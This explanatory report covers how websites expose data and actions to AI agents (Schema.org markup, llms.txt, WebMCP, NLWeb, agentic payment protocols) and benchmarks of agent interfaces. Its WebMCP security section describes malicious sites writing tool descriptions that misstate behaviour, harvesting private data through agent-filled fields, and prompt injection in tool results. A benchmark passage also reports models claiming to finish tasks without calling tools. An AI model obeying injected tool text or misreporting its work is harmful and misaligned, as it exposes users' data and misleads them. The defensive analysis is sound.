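Missing data is the easiest fault to count. In 2020, Google Research's *An Analysis of Online Datasets Using Dataset Search* examined research and government datasets that publishers had described with Schema.org. Only 34% specified a licence, and Google could recognise the licence in 72% of those cases. A program could establish the terms of reuse for about a quarter of the datasets (0.34 × 0.72 = 0.24). The others might have been free to use, but a program could not determine this from the markup.

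Pages often have no markup at all for an item they contain, such as a video. In HTTP Archive's 2024 data, 5% to 6% of pages had a video, but only 0.9% had `VideoObject` markup.

Wrong types are harder to count because a type can be valid but unhelpful. `WebSite`, which Google treats as a type for home pages, is the third most common type on inner pages in HTTP Archive's data. An agent that reads it on a product page learns the shop's name but nothing about the product. PPC Land notes that far more domains use `Article` than the more precise `NewsArticle`. This may be because news publishers choose too general a type, but the counts alone can't prove it, since many articles aren't news.

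The vocabulary itself allows the same property to take several forms. For a restaurant, *acceptsReservations* can be a true/false value, the URL of a booking page, or the word "Yes" or "No", which Schema.org keeps for compatibility with older sites. Between 100,000 and one million domains use this property. All three forms are valid, so a program that expects only one will misread correct markup.

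The Schema.org usage data records only whether a term is present, so it cannot show how often markup contradicts the visible page. Shop B's "199,00" counts the same as a correct price. To measure contradictions, someone would have to extract the price from each page's visible text, the difficult task that structured data was meant to avoid, and compare it with the markup at the same moment.

### Why the gaps persist

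Site owners add structured data mainly to improve how their sites appear in search results. Google can show a product's price and star rating under a link, so shops that want this fill in the properties Google asks for. As a result, properties such as `price`, `availability` and `aggregateRating` appear on one million to ten million domains. `FAQPage` is in the same range because Google used to display questions and answers from it. Google later cut back that feature, but the markup is still there. Shops get no visible benefit from adding a property that agents need but no search feature uses.

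Software generates much of the markup. A content management system such as WordPress, or a plug-in for it, fills a template from whatever fields the site's database has. If shop B's database keeps the model and colour together in one title field, the template cannot publish the colour separately. PPC Land attributes the types for page headers, footers and sidebars, each found on more than a million domains, to WordPress rather than to publishers' decisions. HTTP Archive suspects that such templates also copy `WebSite` onto inner pages.

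Mistakes in structured data can go unnoticed for years. Customers complain when a visible price is wrong, but they never see the JSON-LD. Search companies' validation tools focus on the properties their own search features use. AI products may eventually give site owners a stronger reason to maintain the rest. According to HTTP Archive, Microsoft has confirmed that Bing uses Schema.org markup to help its models distinguish products, reviews and expert articles. This markup helps the models understand pages, but an agent making a purchase also needs to know how to place the order.

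### Markup for actions

Schema.org has had a way to describe actions since April 2014. *Potential Actions*, its guide to the method, starts from a property called `potentialAction`, which attaches a possible action to a thing, such as watching to a film or buying to a product. The action's `target` gives the address to which a program sends its request. Where an address isn't enough, an `EntryPoint` can add the HTTP method and the data formats. Properties ending in `-input` list what the program must supply, and those ending in `-output` list what it will get back. A site can describe its search box like this:

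```json
{
  "@context": "https://schema.org",
  "@type": "WebSite",
  "url": "https://shop.example/",
  "potentialAction": {
    "@type": "SearchAction",
    "target": "https://shop.example/search?q={q}",
    "query-input": "required maxlength=100 name=q"
  }
}
```

To search for headphones, a program replaces `{q}` with the search term and requests the resulting address. In the guide's example for `BuyAction`, the program sends a purchase request, and the shop returns an order number, a confirmation number and the status of the order. The example contains much of what an MCP tool definition does, including the operation's name and inputs, but it does not cover payment, login or the customer's consent. The shop still has to build the service behind the address.

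Almost no sites use action markup in this way. `SearchAction` appears on more than 10 million domains because Google used to show a search box under some results. Google retired the box in November 2024, but the markup stayed because sites had no need to remove it. Lumar's *schema:Action*, documentation for a tool that checks websites, describes nearly all existing action markup as `SearchAction` boilerplate from content management systems. `UseAction`, the type for using an object for its intended purpose, appears on only 1,000 to 10,000 domains.

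Lack of demand is a likely cause. Search Engine Roundtable's *Schema.org Actions* (2014) recounts that when a reporter asked Google and Bing at launch how they might use the types, Bing gave some details and Google gave none. Twelve years later, Lumar finds that no agent vendor has committed to carrying out actions through this markup. A shop that writes a careful `BuyAction` can therefore expect few programs to use it, and an AI company that supports `BuyAction` will find few shops that offer it. Newer attempts to break this deadlock include WebMCP, a proposed browser interface through which a page offers tools to an agent, and NLWeb, through which a site answers questions with structured data.

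### `llms.txt` and `robots.txt`

Some sites publish a separate text file for language models at a fixed address, `/llms.txt`. The file is in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and links, and gives a short guide to the site's content. A shop's file might look like this:

```markdown
# Example Audio
> Headphones and speakers, delivered within the EU.

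## Products
- [Headphones](https://shop.example/headphones.md): Models, prices and stock

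## Policies
- [Returns](https://shop.example/returns.md): Conditions and deadlines
```

The format works well for software documentation. HexDocs' *SchemaOrg*, the file for a programming library that produces Schema.org markup, lists guides and code modules with a one-line description of each. A coding agent can read this index and fetch only the page it needs, much as a host can load only a few of a hundred tool definitions.

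HTTP Archive found a valid `llms.txt` on about 2% of sites in 2025, or 324,184 files in its mobile crawl. Comments in the files link 39.6% of them to the WordPress plug-in All in One SEO and 3.6% to another, Yoast SEO. Many site owners may not know they have the file, so these numbers are weak evidence that publishers believe in the format.

There is even less evidence that AI systems read `llms.txt`. Google has repeatedly said that it doesn't use the file. HTTP Archive credits Anthropic with taking a lead on the format, but that doesn't show that Claude looks for the file when it visits a site. Server logs would be better evidence if they showed AI companies' programs regularly requesting the file and then following its links. An agent can read an `llms.txt` when a user or developer gives it the address. Maintaining the file gives the shop another copy of its information to keep up to date.

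`robots.txt` is an older file with a different purpose. It lists the parts of a site that automated crawlers may or may not fetch, and it can set separate rules for each crawler:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
```

With these lines, the site asks OpenAI's crawler GPTBot to stay away entirely and all other crawlers to avoid the checkout pages. The file doesn't describe the products. Its format has been a formal internet standard since 2022, and 85% of the sites in HTTP Archive's survey returned such a file. Rules that name AI crawlers are becoming more common. GPTBot appeared in 4.5% of files on desktop sites in 2025, up from 2.9% a year earlier, and Anthropic's ClaudeBot rose from 1.9% to 3.6%. These rules aren't necessarily bans, because a site can also name a crawler to allow it.

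`robots.txt` cannot enforce its rules, so reputable crawlers follow them and others ignore them. HTTP Archive likens the file to a code of conduct. It also suits agents poorly, because a site owner may object to a company collecting pages to train a model but welcome an agent buying headphones for a user. OpenAI uses a separate name, ChatGPT-User, for visits made at a user's request, so an owner can treat them differently from crawling for training. But an agent that controls the user's own browser may look like any other visitor.

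### A framework for agent-ready websites

A site can have good markup and still have a basket button that an agent cannot find. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (Elnaffar and Rashidi, 2026) proposes a framework for online shops that addresses markup and page controls together. Its first dimension, interpretability, is how well an agent can understand the content through structured data, clear headings and HTML tags that match their purpose. The second, executability, is how reliably the agent can act. This depends on identifiable buttons and forms, and the site might also offer an API or an MCP server. The third, decision reliability, depends on evidence for the shop's claims, such as reviews and certificates, and on dates that show whether a price or policy is current.

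The framework is a proposal, but Elnaffar and Rashidi tested some of it on a mock shop. The shop had two versions with the same products, prices and stock. The baseline version embedded the product data in JavaScript. The agent-ready version also offered it as JSON-LD and JSON files, labelled its buttons and other controls more explicitly, and added pages of evidence, dates and clearer product information. Three models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, each attempted five tasks ten times on both versions through the same browser software, for 300 runs in total. Two annotators graded each run as a pass, a partial success or a failure.

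The agents passed 134 of 150 runs on the agent-ready version and 74 of 150 on the baseline, or 89.3% against 49.3%. Partial successes fell from 43 to 3 and failures from 33 to 13. Most of the improvement therefore came from agents completing answers that they had previously got only partly right. They also needed fewer steps, 6.49 on average instead of 9.31. The gains differed greatly between tasks:

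| Task | Passes, baseline | Passes, agent-ready |
|---|---|---|
| Stock check and basket | 73.3% | 96.7% |
| Extracting product details | 23.3% | 100% |
| Comparing products | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Choosing under several constraints | 60.0% | 76.7% |
| Finding a store policy | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The two largest gains are unlikely to be due to chance, and they are in the kind of work the headphone example requires. The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. Some agents chose the wrong product even though they had all the information they needed, and better markup cannot prevent that error.

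Elnaffar and Rashidi changed the data, the labels and the supporting information together, so their experiment doesn't show which change helped. They call for tests that isolate each feature. The gain might have come mostly from better labels, and the agents might never have read the JSON-LD. The agent-ready version also contained extra information, so part of the improvement may be due to content rather than format. Ten runs of the same task with the same model, at a setting that minimises random variation, are also much weaker evidence than ten different tasks.

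The mock shop had no MCP server, so the experiment did not test that part of the proposal. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better on the baseline. Unlike the mock shop, real shops have prices and stock that change every day, so someone has to keep the structured data markup up to date.

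## Interfaces that websites build for agents

Good markup helps an agent find a price, but the agent still has to use the page's menus and buttons to buy anything. The proposed WebMCP interface lets a page offer its own functions to the agent as tools. A shop can use WebMCP without building an MCP server, and the user can watch the results appear on the page.

WebMCP's name is misleading because, although it borrows the form of MCP's tool definitions, the page and the browser don't exchange any of the protocol messages that MCP clients and servers use.

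### From registration to result

Suppose a user has shop A's page for the Norvik H5 headphones open and asks an agent in the browser to put two pairs in the basket. When the page loaded, its script registered this tool:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "add_to_basket",
  description: "Add a product to the customer's basket.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
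      sku: { type: "string", description: "Product code" },
      quantity: { type: "integer", minimum: 1 }
    },
    required: ["sku", "quantity"]
  },
  async execute({ sku, quantity }) {
    const basket = await shop.addItem(sku, quantity);
    return `The basket now holds ${basket.count} items.`;
  }
});
```

The agent asks the browser for the page's tools and adds the name, description and schema it receives to the model's context. The model writes a call with a product code and the quantity 2. The browser runs the `execute` function inside the page and passes the returned sentence to the agent as the tool result. If `shop.addItem` is the function behind the visible basket button, the basket icon changes as well.

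The page can add and remove tools as its state changes, so a shop might register a checkout tool only once the basket has something in it. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT's Browser*, a tool disappears when the user closes the page it came from.

A site can also turn an existing HTML form into a tool by adding attributes, some of which InfoQ (2026) illustrates with a flight search:

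```html
<form action="/search" toolname="search_products"
      tooldescription="Search the shop's catalogue." toolautosubmit>
  <input name="q" toolparamdescription="Product name" required>
  <button type="submit">Search</button>
</form>
```

In the declarative version, the browser builds the input schema from the form's fields. If `toolautosubmit` is set, the agent's call submits the form; otherwise the agent fills in the fields and the user presses the button. This version takes little work, and the tool stays consistent with the page because the tool and the form are the same thing. It suits tasks that already look like forms. Filtering a list on the page or adding a layer in a picture editor usually needs the JavaScript version, which the draft calls imperative.

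In both versions, the code runs in the user's existing session. If the user has signed in to a shop, the tool can reach their basket and orders without a separate login. Reusing sessions was the original appeal of the idea, which community notes from the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group trace to Alex Nahas, an engineer at Amazon. Amazon had an internal MCP server with thousands of tools, but MCP required an authorization standard that few of the company's internal services supported. Employees had already signed in through their browsers, so Nahas built an extension that let pages offer tools using those sessions.

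### An experimental draft

*WebMCP* is a draft from the Web Machine Learning Community Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops many of the web's standards. W3C community groups can publish drafts that the consortium has not endorsed, and *WebMCP* carries a notice that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the track to become one. Its editors work for Microsoft and Google.

Chrome has offered WebMCP in an origin trial since version 149. An origin trial lets registered sites use an experimental feature with ordinary visitors for a limited time. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) records approval for versions 149 to 156 and an estimated general release in 157. On 26 November, *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) still labelled the feature an origin trial and described additions for Chrome 159 and 160. Development is continuing, but these planned additions don't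 show that WebMCP has reached general release. Microsoft Edge began its own trial with version 150, and Microsoft's *WebMCP* registration page gave 17 November 2026 as the expiry date.

Early adopters of WebMCP have had to rewrite their code several times. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) reports that the editors cut two functions in March and replaced another weeks later, and that the whole interface moved from `navigator.modelContext` to `document.modelContext`. Tutorials from early 2026 therefore often show code that no longer matches the draft.

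OpenAI added WebMCP to the browser in its ChatGPT desktop app on 25 August. In October, Journal du Net's *Comment ouvrir votre site aux agents IA avec WebMCP* named ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as the only consumer agents with built-in support, which Claude and Gemini lacked.

#### The other browser makers

WebKit, the Apple-led project that develops Safari's engine, formally opposed WebMCP on 11 June 2026. Its reviewers argue that if an agent can't find a page's basket button, the HTML is deficient, and fixing it would also help people who use screen readers. They add that a second description in JavaScript helps only agents, and that the model still has to choose a tool from an ambiguous description in ordinary language.

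Mozilla, which makes Firefox, took a neutral position. Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who co-edits the draft, wrote on 9 October that the editors were changing the interface to win Mozilla's support. On 5 November the unofficial guide *WebMCP* still listed Mozilla's position as under discussion.

The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposed web features, has not agreed on a verdict on WebMCP. In its interim comment of 26 October (W3C TAG, *Incubation*, 2026), the group accepts that agents that operate pages by clicking can be slow and brittle, and that WebMCP addresses this. But TAG members fear a "web for agents" with functions that people can't reach. Some want the form version fully worked out before the JavaScript version ships.

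Farolino answers that developers have already chosen JavaScript. He reported about 172 million registrations of JavaScript tools in Chrome's trial and about 20,000 of form tools. The 20,000 figure is doubtful, because the minutes of a meeting the day before record him mentioning a couple of million form registrations, but JavaScript leads by a wide margin on either count. Registrations are also a poor measure of developers' preferences. If a platform's template registers ten tools each time a page loads, one decision by that platform can produce millions of registrations.

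The accessibility objection is harder to dismiss. *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (2026), a blog essay, points to an `addToCart` example in the draft that bypasses the page and contacts the shop's server directly. If the visible button doesn't work with a keyboard, an agent can still add the item but a keyboard user can't, and the shop has one less reason to notice the problem. The essay favors keeping WebMCP, because an accessibility tree can describe a date field but not the whole task of booking a trip for a family. It proposes tying each tool to controls that people can use.

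In *WebMCP is an exciting feature built for the wrong target*, Valkhof (2026) would give the tools to people as well as agents. Valkhof, who builds software for testing WebMCP, mocked up a browser with a bar that lists the page's tools for the user. A browser could generate a tidy form from a tool's name, description and schema, since none of these requires a language model.

### The visited site writes the definition

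A user normally chooses which MCP servers to connect, but with WebMCP, any page the user opens can offer tools. The site writes both a tool's description and its code, and the browser can't check that they match. *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* reproduces WebKit's objection, which quotes the draft's statement that there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior."

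Access to the session alone gives a dishonest shop little new, since it already controls its own server and can alter a customer's basket there. The information the agent brings is more useful to it. In *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of Microsoft slides, Huang (2025) assumes that agents may hold browsing history, payment details and material from other websites. A shop could give its search tool a required field for the customer's home address or income. An agent that knows the answer may fill it in, giving the shop data the user never typed.

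A tool's description can also be wrong about what the tool does. A tool described as showing the final price could actually place the order, and the shop could then claim that the customer's agent had asked for the order. Tool definitions and results can contain prompt injections, and even an honest shop's tool may return a customer review that contains one.

Farolino argues that none of this is specific to WebMCP, because an agent can type the same private details into an ordinary form. He wants the protection built into agents. Matthew Atkinson of the TAG replied that a new web platform feature should improve on the current situation, and that standardising WebMCP with its risks unresolved would make things worse. WebMCP may make some attacks easier, since an attacker can use a labelled field to request exactly the data they want. It also makes checking easier, because software can inspect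 a tool's name and arguments before the browser runs anything, while a click at a screen position gives it much less to inspect.

#### What the browser enforces

The browser's rules mostly control which websites can reach one another's tools:

- The interface works only on pages that arrive over an encrypted connection.
- A frame from another website, such as an embedded advertisement, can't register tools unless the surrounding page grants it permission. A site can also switch off registration for its own pages.
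- Other websites can't see or call a page's tools by default. To share one, its author must list the other site under `exposedTo`, and that site must ask for it by origin.

These rules don't protect the user from the site that wrote the tool. They also don't restrict third-party code that the site loads directly into its page, because the browser treats that code as the site's own. An analytics script could therefore register a tool that appears to come from the shop.

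Other safeguards depend on the tool's author and the agent. An author can mark a tool with `readOnlyHint` if it changes nothing, `consequentialHint` if it does something serious such as spending money, and `untrustedContentHint` if its results include text from outsiders. All three are false by default. An agent can use them to decide when to ask the user, but a malicious shop can leave `consequentialHint` unset on a tool that buys things. The draft also has a function that lets a tool pause and ask the user for confirmation, but the author has to call it.

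Chrome's tool security guidance (Chrome for Developers, 2026) recommends limiting a tool's description to 500 characters and its result to 1,500. These limits are advice to honest developers, whose tools might trigger an agent's own protections if the text is long. The guidance also says that guaranteeing safety inside a language model is impossible.

The agent's maker has to enforce the remaining safeguards. OpenAI treats tool definitions and results from websites as untrusted and reviews every tool call for safety. ChatGPT asks the user before it interacts with a site and again before purchases, deletions or messages, and an arrow in the address bar shows that the page has tools. OpenAI chose these measures, and another company could build an agent that uses the same tools without them.

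### NLWeb and the site's own data

WebMCP needs an open page, while NLWeb lets an agent send questions to the website's server. Microsoft introduced NLWeb as open-source software in mid-2025, and each installation can also act as an MCP server, according to The Decoder's *Google's WebMCP moves the web closer to becoming a structured database*.

Before it can answer anything, the site loads its content into a database that can search by meaning. Much of this content is the Schema.org data that the site already publishes, and product feeds or article feeds can supply the rest. An agent then sends a question such as "black headphones under 250 euros" to the site's `/ask` address. If the question follows an earlier one ("any cheaper ones?"), a language model first rewrites it so that it makes sense alone. The database retrieves likely items, a model scores each of them against the question, and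 the site returns the best in a form like this:

```json
{
  "query_id": "q81",
  "results": [{
    "url": "https://shop.example/norvik-h5",
    "name": "Norvik H5",
    "score": 92,
    "description": "Black headphones within the budget.",
    "schema_object": {
      "@type": "Product",
      "color": "Black",
      "offers": { "price": "209.00", "priceCurrency": "EUR" }
    }
  }]
}
```

In this NLWeb mode, the item comes from the database and the model writes the description. The model can rank products badly or describe them wrongly, but it can't add a product the shop doesn't have. NLWeb can also summarise the results or compose a full answer, which leaves more room for error.

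NLWeb's answers can be only as good as the site's data. Shop B's record has no currency or stock status, so its `schema_object` would lack them too. The written description might even hide the missing currency if the model assumes euros and calls the headphones a bargain. A site that wants to use NLWeb therefore has to fix its data first, which gives it a reason to fill in properties that no search engine rewards.

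### One purchase, up to the payment

Shopify, which hosts online shops, now supplies 10 WebMCP tools on every storefront built with its standard template language. Agents can use them to search the catalogue and fill the basket. The `proceed_to_checkout` tool only takes the customer to the checkout page, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*. The customer then pays manually, so the agent never has authority to spend.

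Agentic commerce protocols also cover payment. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published one, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. In its first version, a shop publishes a product feed with identifiers, prices and stock, and runs a checkout service that accepts a fixed set of requests.

Suppose the user chooses the headphones at 209 euros. The AI application sends the shop the product's identifier, the quantity and the delivery address. The shop replies with delivery options and a total, say 214 euros with postage. When the user confirms, the application sends the card details to a payment provider along with limits on their use:

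```json
{
  "reason": "one_time",
  "max_amount": 21400,
  "currency": "eur",
  "merchant_id": "shop_a",
  "checkout_session_id": "chk_52",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-04T20:00:00Z"
}
```

The amount is in cents. The provider returns a payment token, and the application passes it to the shop in place of the card number. The shop charges 214 euros and sends back an order confirmation. It remains the seller and is responsible for delivery and returns as usual.

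The provider can refuse if the shop tries to charge 500 euros or a thief presents the token at another shop. But the limits don't establish that the user wanted these headphones. The token would still be valid if an injected instruction had steered the agent to a worse product at the same price. The protection against that is the user's check of the basket before confirming.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from September 2025, focuses on proving that the user consented to a purchase. The user cryptographically signs a mandate for a particular basket and price. For purchases made while the user is away, the mandate instead states conditions, such as black headphones for less than 200 euros before Friday. Looser conditions give the agent more room to make a poor choice. In a dispute, the shop and the bank can compare the order with what the user signed.

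| Approach | Who writes the description | Where the code runs | Whose login it uses | What is standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | The server's developer | The user's computer or a remote server | Credentials given to the client or server | Messages, tool definitions and results |
| WebMCP | The site, or a platform acting for it | The page in the user's browser | The user's existing session | Browser functions for registering and calling tools, in a draft |
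| NLWeb | The site, through its data; a model adds summaries | The site's server | Often none, for public content | The question and the format of the answer |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The shop, in its product feed | The shop's server and the payment provider | The AI company's credentials, plus a limited payment token | Product feed, checkout requests and payment limits |

### Why a site might decline

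A shop earns money when an agent buys something, but a site funded by advertising needs people to view its pages. If a recipe site earns 10 euros per thousand page views, a visitor who opens four recipes brings in 4 cents. If the visitor's agent sends one NLWeb question instead, the site shows no advertisements and also pays for searching the database and running the model. The protocol includes no payment to the site by default, but the site might recover the money by charging agents or by keeping full recipes for subscribers.

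WebMCP threatens such a site less because the page stays open. Chrome's developers present this as an advantage over MCP, since "the agent is a guest on your platform" and the site keeps its design and branding. The advertisements still load, but advertisers may not want to pay for them if the user reads only the agent's summary. Similarly, an agent may skip a shop's recommendations and special offers when it adds a product to the basket.

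Control can also pass to the company that hosts the site. Shopify wrote the tools and descriptions for its merchants and switched them on by default in August. According to Search Engine Journal, Shopify's documentation doesn't address whether merchants can edit the descriptions or turn off individual tools. Cloudflare, which delivers web traffic for other companies, has a preview feature that adds tools to a customer's pages without changing the site's code. Small shops get an interface they could not have afforded to build. But the number of sites with tools will be a poor measure of how many owners wanted them, as is also true of the markup that WordPress plug-ins generate.

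How much work a site must do to write its own tools depends on its existing code. Chromium's developers hope that most JavaScript tools will be thin wrappers around functions the page already has, but they acknowledge that sites may have to duplicate functionality. Chrome for Developers (2026) warns that complex sites will probably need refactoring. The site must also retest its tools whenever it changes a feature they use, such as checkout, or the draft specification changes.

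The return on adding WebMCP tools to a site is uncertain. An agent can't discover a page's tools until it visits the page, so the tools alone don't bring in new customers. Search Engine Journal found no published figures from OpenAI or Shopify on completed tasks or purchases, and no evidence that agents prefer sites with tools. The effort may still be worthwhile for a travel site with a difficult booking form, because the site loses a sale when an agent gives up on the form. Journal du Net sees little benefit for a personal blog or a well-organised information site, where an agent can read the page.

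## Measured differences between agent interfaces

Shops have published little about how often agents succeed through each interface, so the evidence comes mostly from test sites that researchers control. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) gave agents the same shopping tasks in the same shops through four interfaces, which did not include WebMCP.

### Four shops through four interfaces

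The four simulated shops offer 4,421 computer parts and other electronics, which the researchers took from Schema.org markup in the October 2024 Common Crawl. The HTML agent uses a browser to read each page's accessibility tree, click links and fill in forms, and it can save notes for later steps. It gets no screenshots because they lowered its performance in earlier tests.

The second agent uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It queries a search engine rather than visiting the shops. The search engine has crawled all four shops, stripped out the markup and menus, and indexed the remaining text. The MCP agent calls search, basket and checkout tools on each shop's own server. The NLWeb agent sends each shop a question in ordinary language and receives Schema.org records, then uses MCP tools for the basket and checkout.

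The 91 tasks fall into four groups. In the first, the agent must find every offer for an exact product, such as a particular AMD processor. In the second, it gets a vague request, such as one for compact keyboards suited to remote work on a laptop. In the third, it must find the cheapest suitable offer, and in the fourth, it must fill a basket or check out. GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each attempted the tasks through every interface.

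The completion rate counts only perfect answers. F1 gives partial credit by combining precision, the share of returned offers that are correct, with recall, the share of correct offers that the agent returned:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If ten offers are correct and an agent returns eight, of which six are correct, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.67. It still gets no credit towards the completion rate.

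| Interface | Completion rate | F1 | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 0.57 | 0.67 | 241,136 | 291 s |
| RAG | 0.68 | 0.77 | 46,667 | 50 s |
| MCP | 0.62 | 0.75 | 139,569 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 0.64 | 0.76 | 71,214 | 53 s |

The HTML agent took about five times as long as the others. It needed 23 steps on average, and each step put another page into the model's context. Its disadvantage in accuracy depended on the task:

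| Task group (F1) | HTML | RAG | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific product | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Vague request | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Cheapest product | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Basket and checkout | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

On vague requests, browsing did slightly better than RAG or MCP. A faster search doesn't help much when the agent misjudges what the user wants. Steiner and colleagues examined the errors GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 made with RAG, MCP and NLWeb. The RAG errors were mostly correct offers that the agents missed, while the MCP and NLWeb errors were mostly wrong offers that they included. Many of the wrong offers were close to the request, such as a kit of memory modules instead of a single module of the same capacity. Agents also sometimes read "more than" as "equal to".

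The overall result agrees with *Beyond Browsing*, an earlier study by Song and colleagues in which API access helped web agents.

### What a common data format changed

MCP standardises how an agent calls a search tool, but not the field names in the results. In the experiment, every MCP shop had its own functions, parameters and result format. One shop might return `price` and another `unit_cost`, and the model had to work out that they meant the same thing. The NLWeb shops all accepted the same kind of question and returned Schema.org fields. Both sets of shops used the same search method, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of a common format.

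That effect was small for accuracy. The completion rates, 0.64 and 0.62, differ by about seven of the 364 combinations of task and model. NLWeb agents used about half as many tokens, but nearly all of the reduction came from two models. Claude Sonnet 4's use fell from 232,374 tokens per task with MCP to 46,415 with NLWeb, and GPT-5's fell from 119,841 to 56,922. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini used almost as many tokens with NLWeb as with MCP. A common format can therefore greatly reduce token use, but how much depends on the model. Some of the reduction may also come from asking in ordinary language instead of filling in each shop's parameters.

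RAG's results are the best evidence that these models can manage without standardised data, since RAG had the highest overall scores and its index contained only plain text. But RAG had another advantage, because one query searched all four shops. The MCP and NLWeb agents needed four queries to search each shop once, so they had fewer chances to refine their searches for the same number of calls.

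The four simulated shops favour all three alternatives to browsing. The offers came from pages that already had markup, and the MCP servers got product data directly from the APIs of the shops' own software, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm done by missing or outdated markup. A model can also cope with a different data format for each of only four shops. With 400 shops, a common format might matter more, but deciding which shops to query would also be a bigger problem.

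The RAG agent could buy things only because the researchers gave it basket and checkout functions, which an ordinary search index lacks. A real index also becomes outdated when prices change, and some sites block crawlers. The HTML result applies to one browser agent on one set of page designs. In Elnaffar and Rashidi's mock shop, browser agents did much better when the site had improved labels and data.

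### The cost of a shopping task

LLM Stats' *MCP Atlas* page listed Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 at 1.50 dollars per million input tokens and 9 dollars per million output tokens. Nearly all the tokens in the experiment were input. At the input price alone, the HTML agent's average task would cost:

241,136 × 1.50 / 1,000,000 = 0.36 dollars

The same calculation gives 21 cents for MCP, 11 cents for NLWeb and 7 cents for RAG. These are minimums, because output tokens cost six times as much as input tokens. Runs averaged no more than 25,000 output tokens with HTML and 5,000 with the other interfaces, so the maximum costs are 55 cents for HTML, 25 for MCP, 14 for NLWeb and 11 for RAG.

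A difference of 25 cents hardly matters to one user buying headphones, but it comes to about 250,000 dollars for a company handling a million such tasks. The estimate assumes that Gemini would use as many tokens as the models in the experiment, which is uncertain given how much those models differed. It also leaves out the cost of building the interfaces and any discount for reusing earlier computation. That discount would probably help the HTML agent most, since it resends a long context over many steps.

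### An interface built on the agent's side

Agents can get a more convenient interface without any change to the website. *WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and the live web and converts every page it fetches into a standard form. The program applies fixed rules to the HTML and doesn't use a language model for the conversion.

Web$hell turns the page into information objects, such as table cells, and action objects, such as menus. Each object has an address, a value and some context. For example, on a clothing page, the cell "Medium" keeps its column label, "Size", and the address of the action that selects that size. The agent can search the stored pages, read only the matching parts and send an action's address to Web$hell, which operates the control on the live page. If the page changes, Web$hell stores the new version and keeps the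 old one for reading.

Kim and colleagues tested Web$hell with GPT-5.6 Luna on six benchmarks, against three other ways of giving the same model web access. Web$hell scored highest on all six. Its clearest gain was on WebArena-Verified, where agents complete tasks on copies of shops, forums and other sites. It completed 67.9% of the tasks, compared with 57.8% for an agent that had search, a browser and stored files as separate tools. On SealQA, a set of questions with conflicting or misleading search results, it answered 72.0% correctly, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative. On a benchmark of written research reports, it led by only 0.534 to 0.528.

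Kim and colleagues also report that Web$hell cost slightly less than the cheapest alternatives, at 2.2 cents instead of 2.4 for a navigation task and 6.2 cents instead of 6.3 for a search task. Its higher success rate is the better reason to use it. When the researchers removed the references that connect information to actions, performance fell and cost rose on both navigation benchmarks, so those references account for at least part of the gain.

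This approach works on sites that will never build an MCP server, but it cannot add facts or labels that a page lacks. Kim and colleagues tested their own system with one model and did not compare it with site-built MCP or NLWeb interfaces, so their results don't measure how much a site's cooperation would help.

### How agents perform with MCP servers

Scale Labs' benchmark *MCP-Atlas* has 1,000 tasks that use 220 tools on 36 real MCP servers. A typical task takes three to six tool calls. In mid-2026 Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest pass rate, 83.6%. LLM Stats listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 77.3% and GPT-5.5 at 75.3%. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may do better.

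The paper that introduced the benchmark reported pass rates above 50% for the top models. Pass rates have risen since then, but perhaps not only because the models improved. In April 2026, Scale Labs replaced the judge that scores the answers, began retrying calls after temporary tool errors, and changed the limit from 20 turns to 100 tool calls. It rescored every model on the leaderboard, so those scores can be compared with one another but not with the scores in the original paper.

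Scores are lower on some other benchmarks. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), which simulates personal applications, no agent exceeded 50% accuracy. Agents did best with email, where most tasks need only a few simple operations, and worst with tools for finding and editing material in long documents. *MCP-Persona* and *MCP-Atlas* differ too much in tasks and scoring for their results to give a general success rate for MCP.

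Agents fail mostly because they don't finish the work. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) analysed 54,000 runs by 24 models on live servers. Of the unmet requirements, 49% involved evidence or values the agent had not fully gathered, 32% a necessary tool it never reached, and 18% invented arguments. Only 1.5% came from confusing one server with another. Some of the 49% may be correct work that a cautious scoring program rejected.

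*MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026) likewise attributes failures more to the order of actions and the construction of arguments than to the choice of tool. However, the models it tested also had trouble selecting tools, with an F1 of only 0.61 to 0.67. In the condition with the highest error rate, models called no tool in 28.2% of cases, and some claimed to have completed the task anyway.

Real servers also break down, and tests on working servers may not reveal the effects. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injected faults into 25 tasks, and the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23. Larger models were no more tolerant of faults. Even among runs that the agents finished both with and without faults, the score fell by 57%. An agent can therefore finish a task but return a poor result, which a user may find harder to notice than an error message.

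### Whether better models make special interfaces unnecessary

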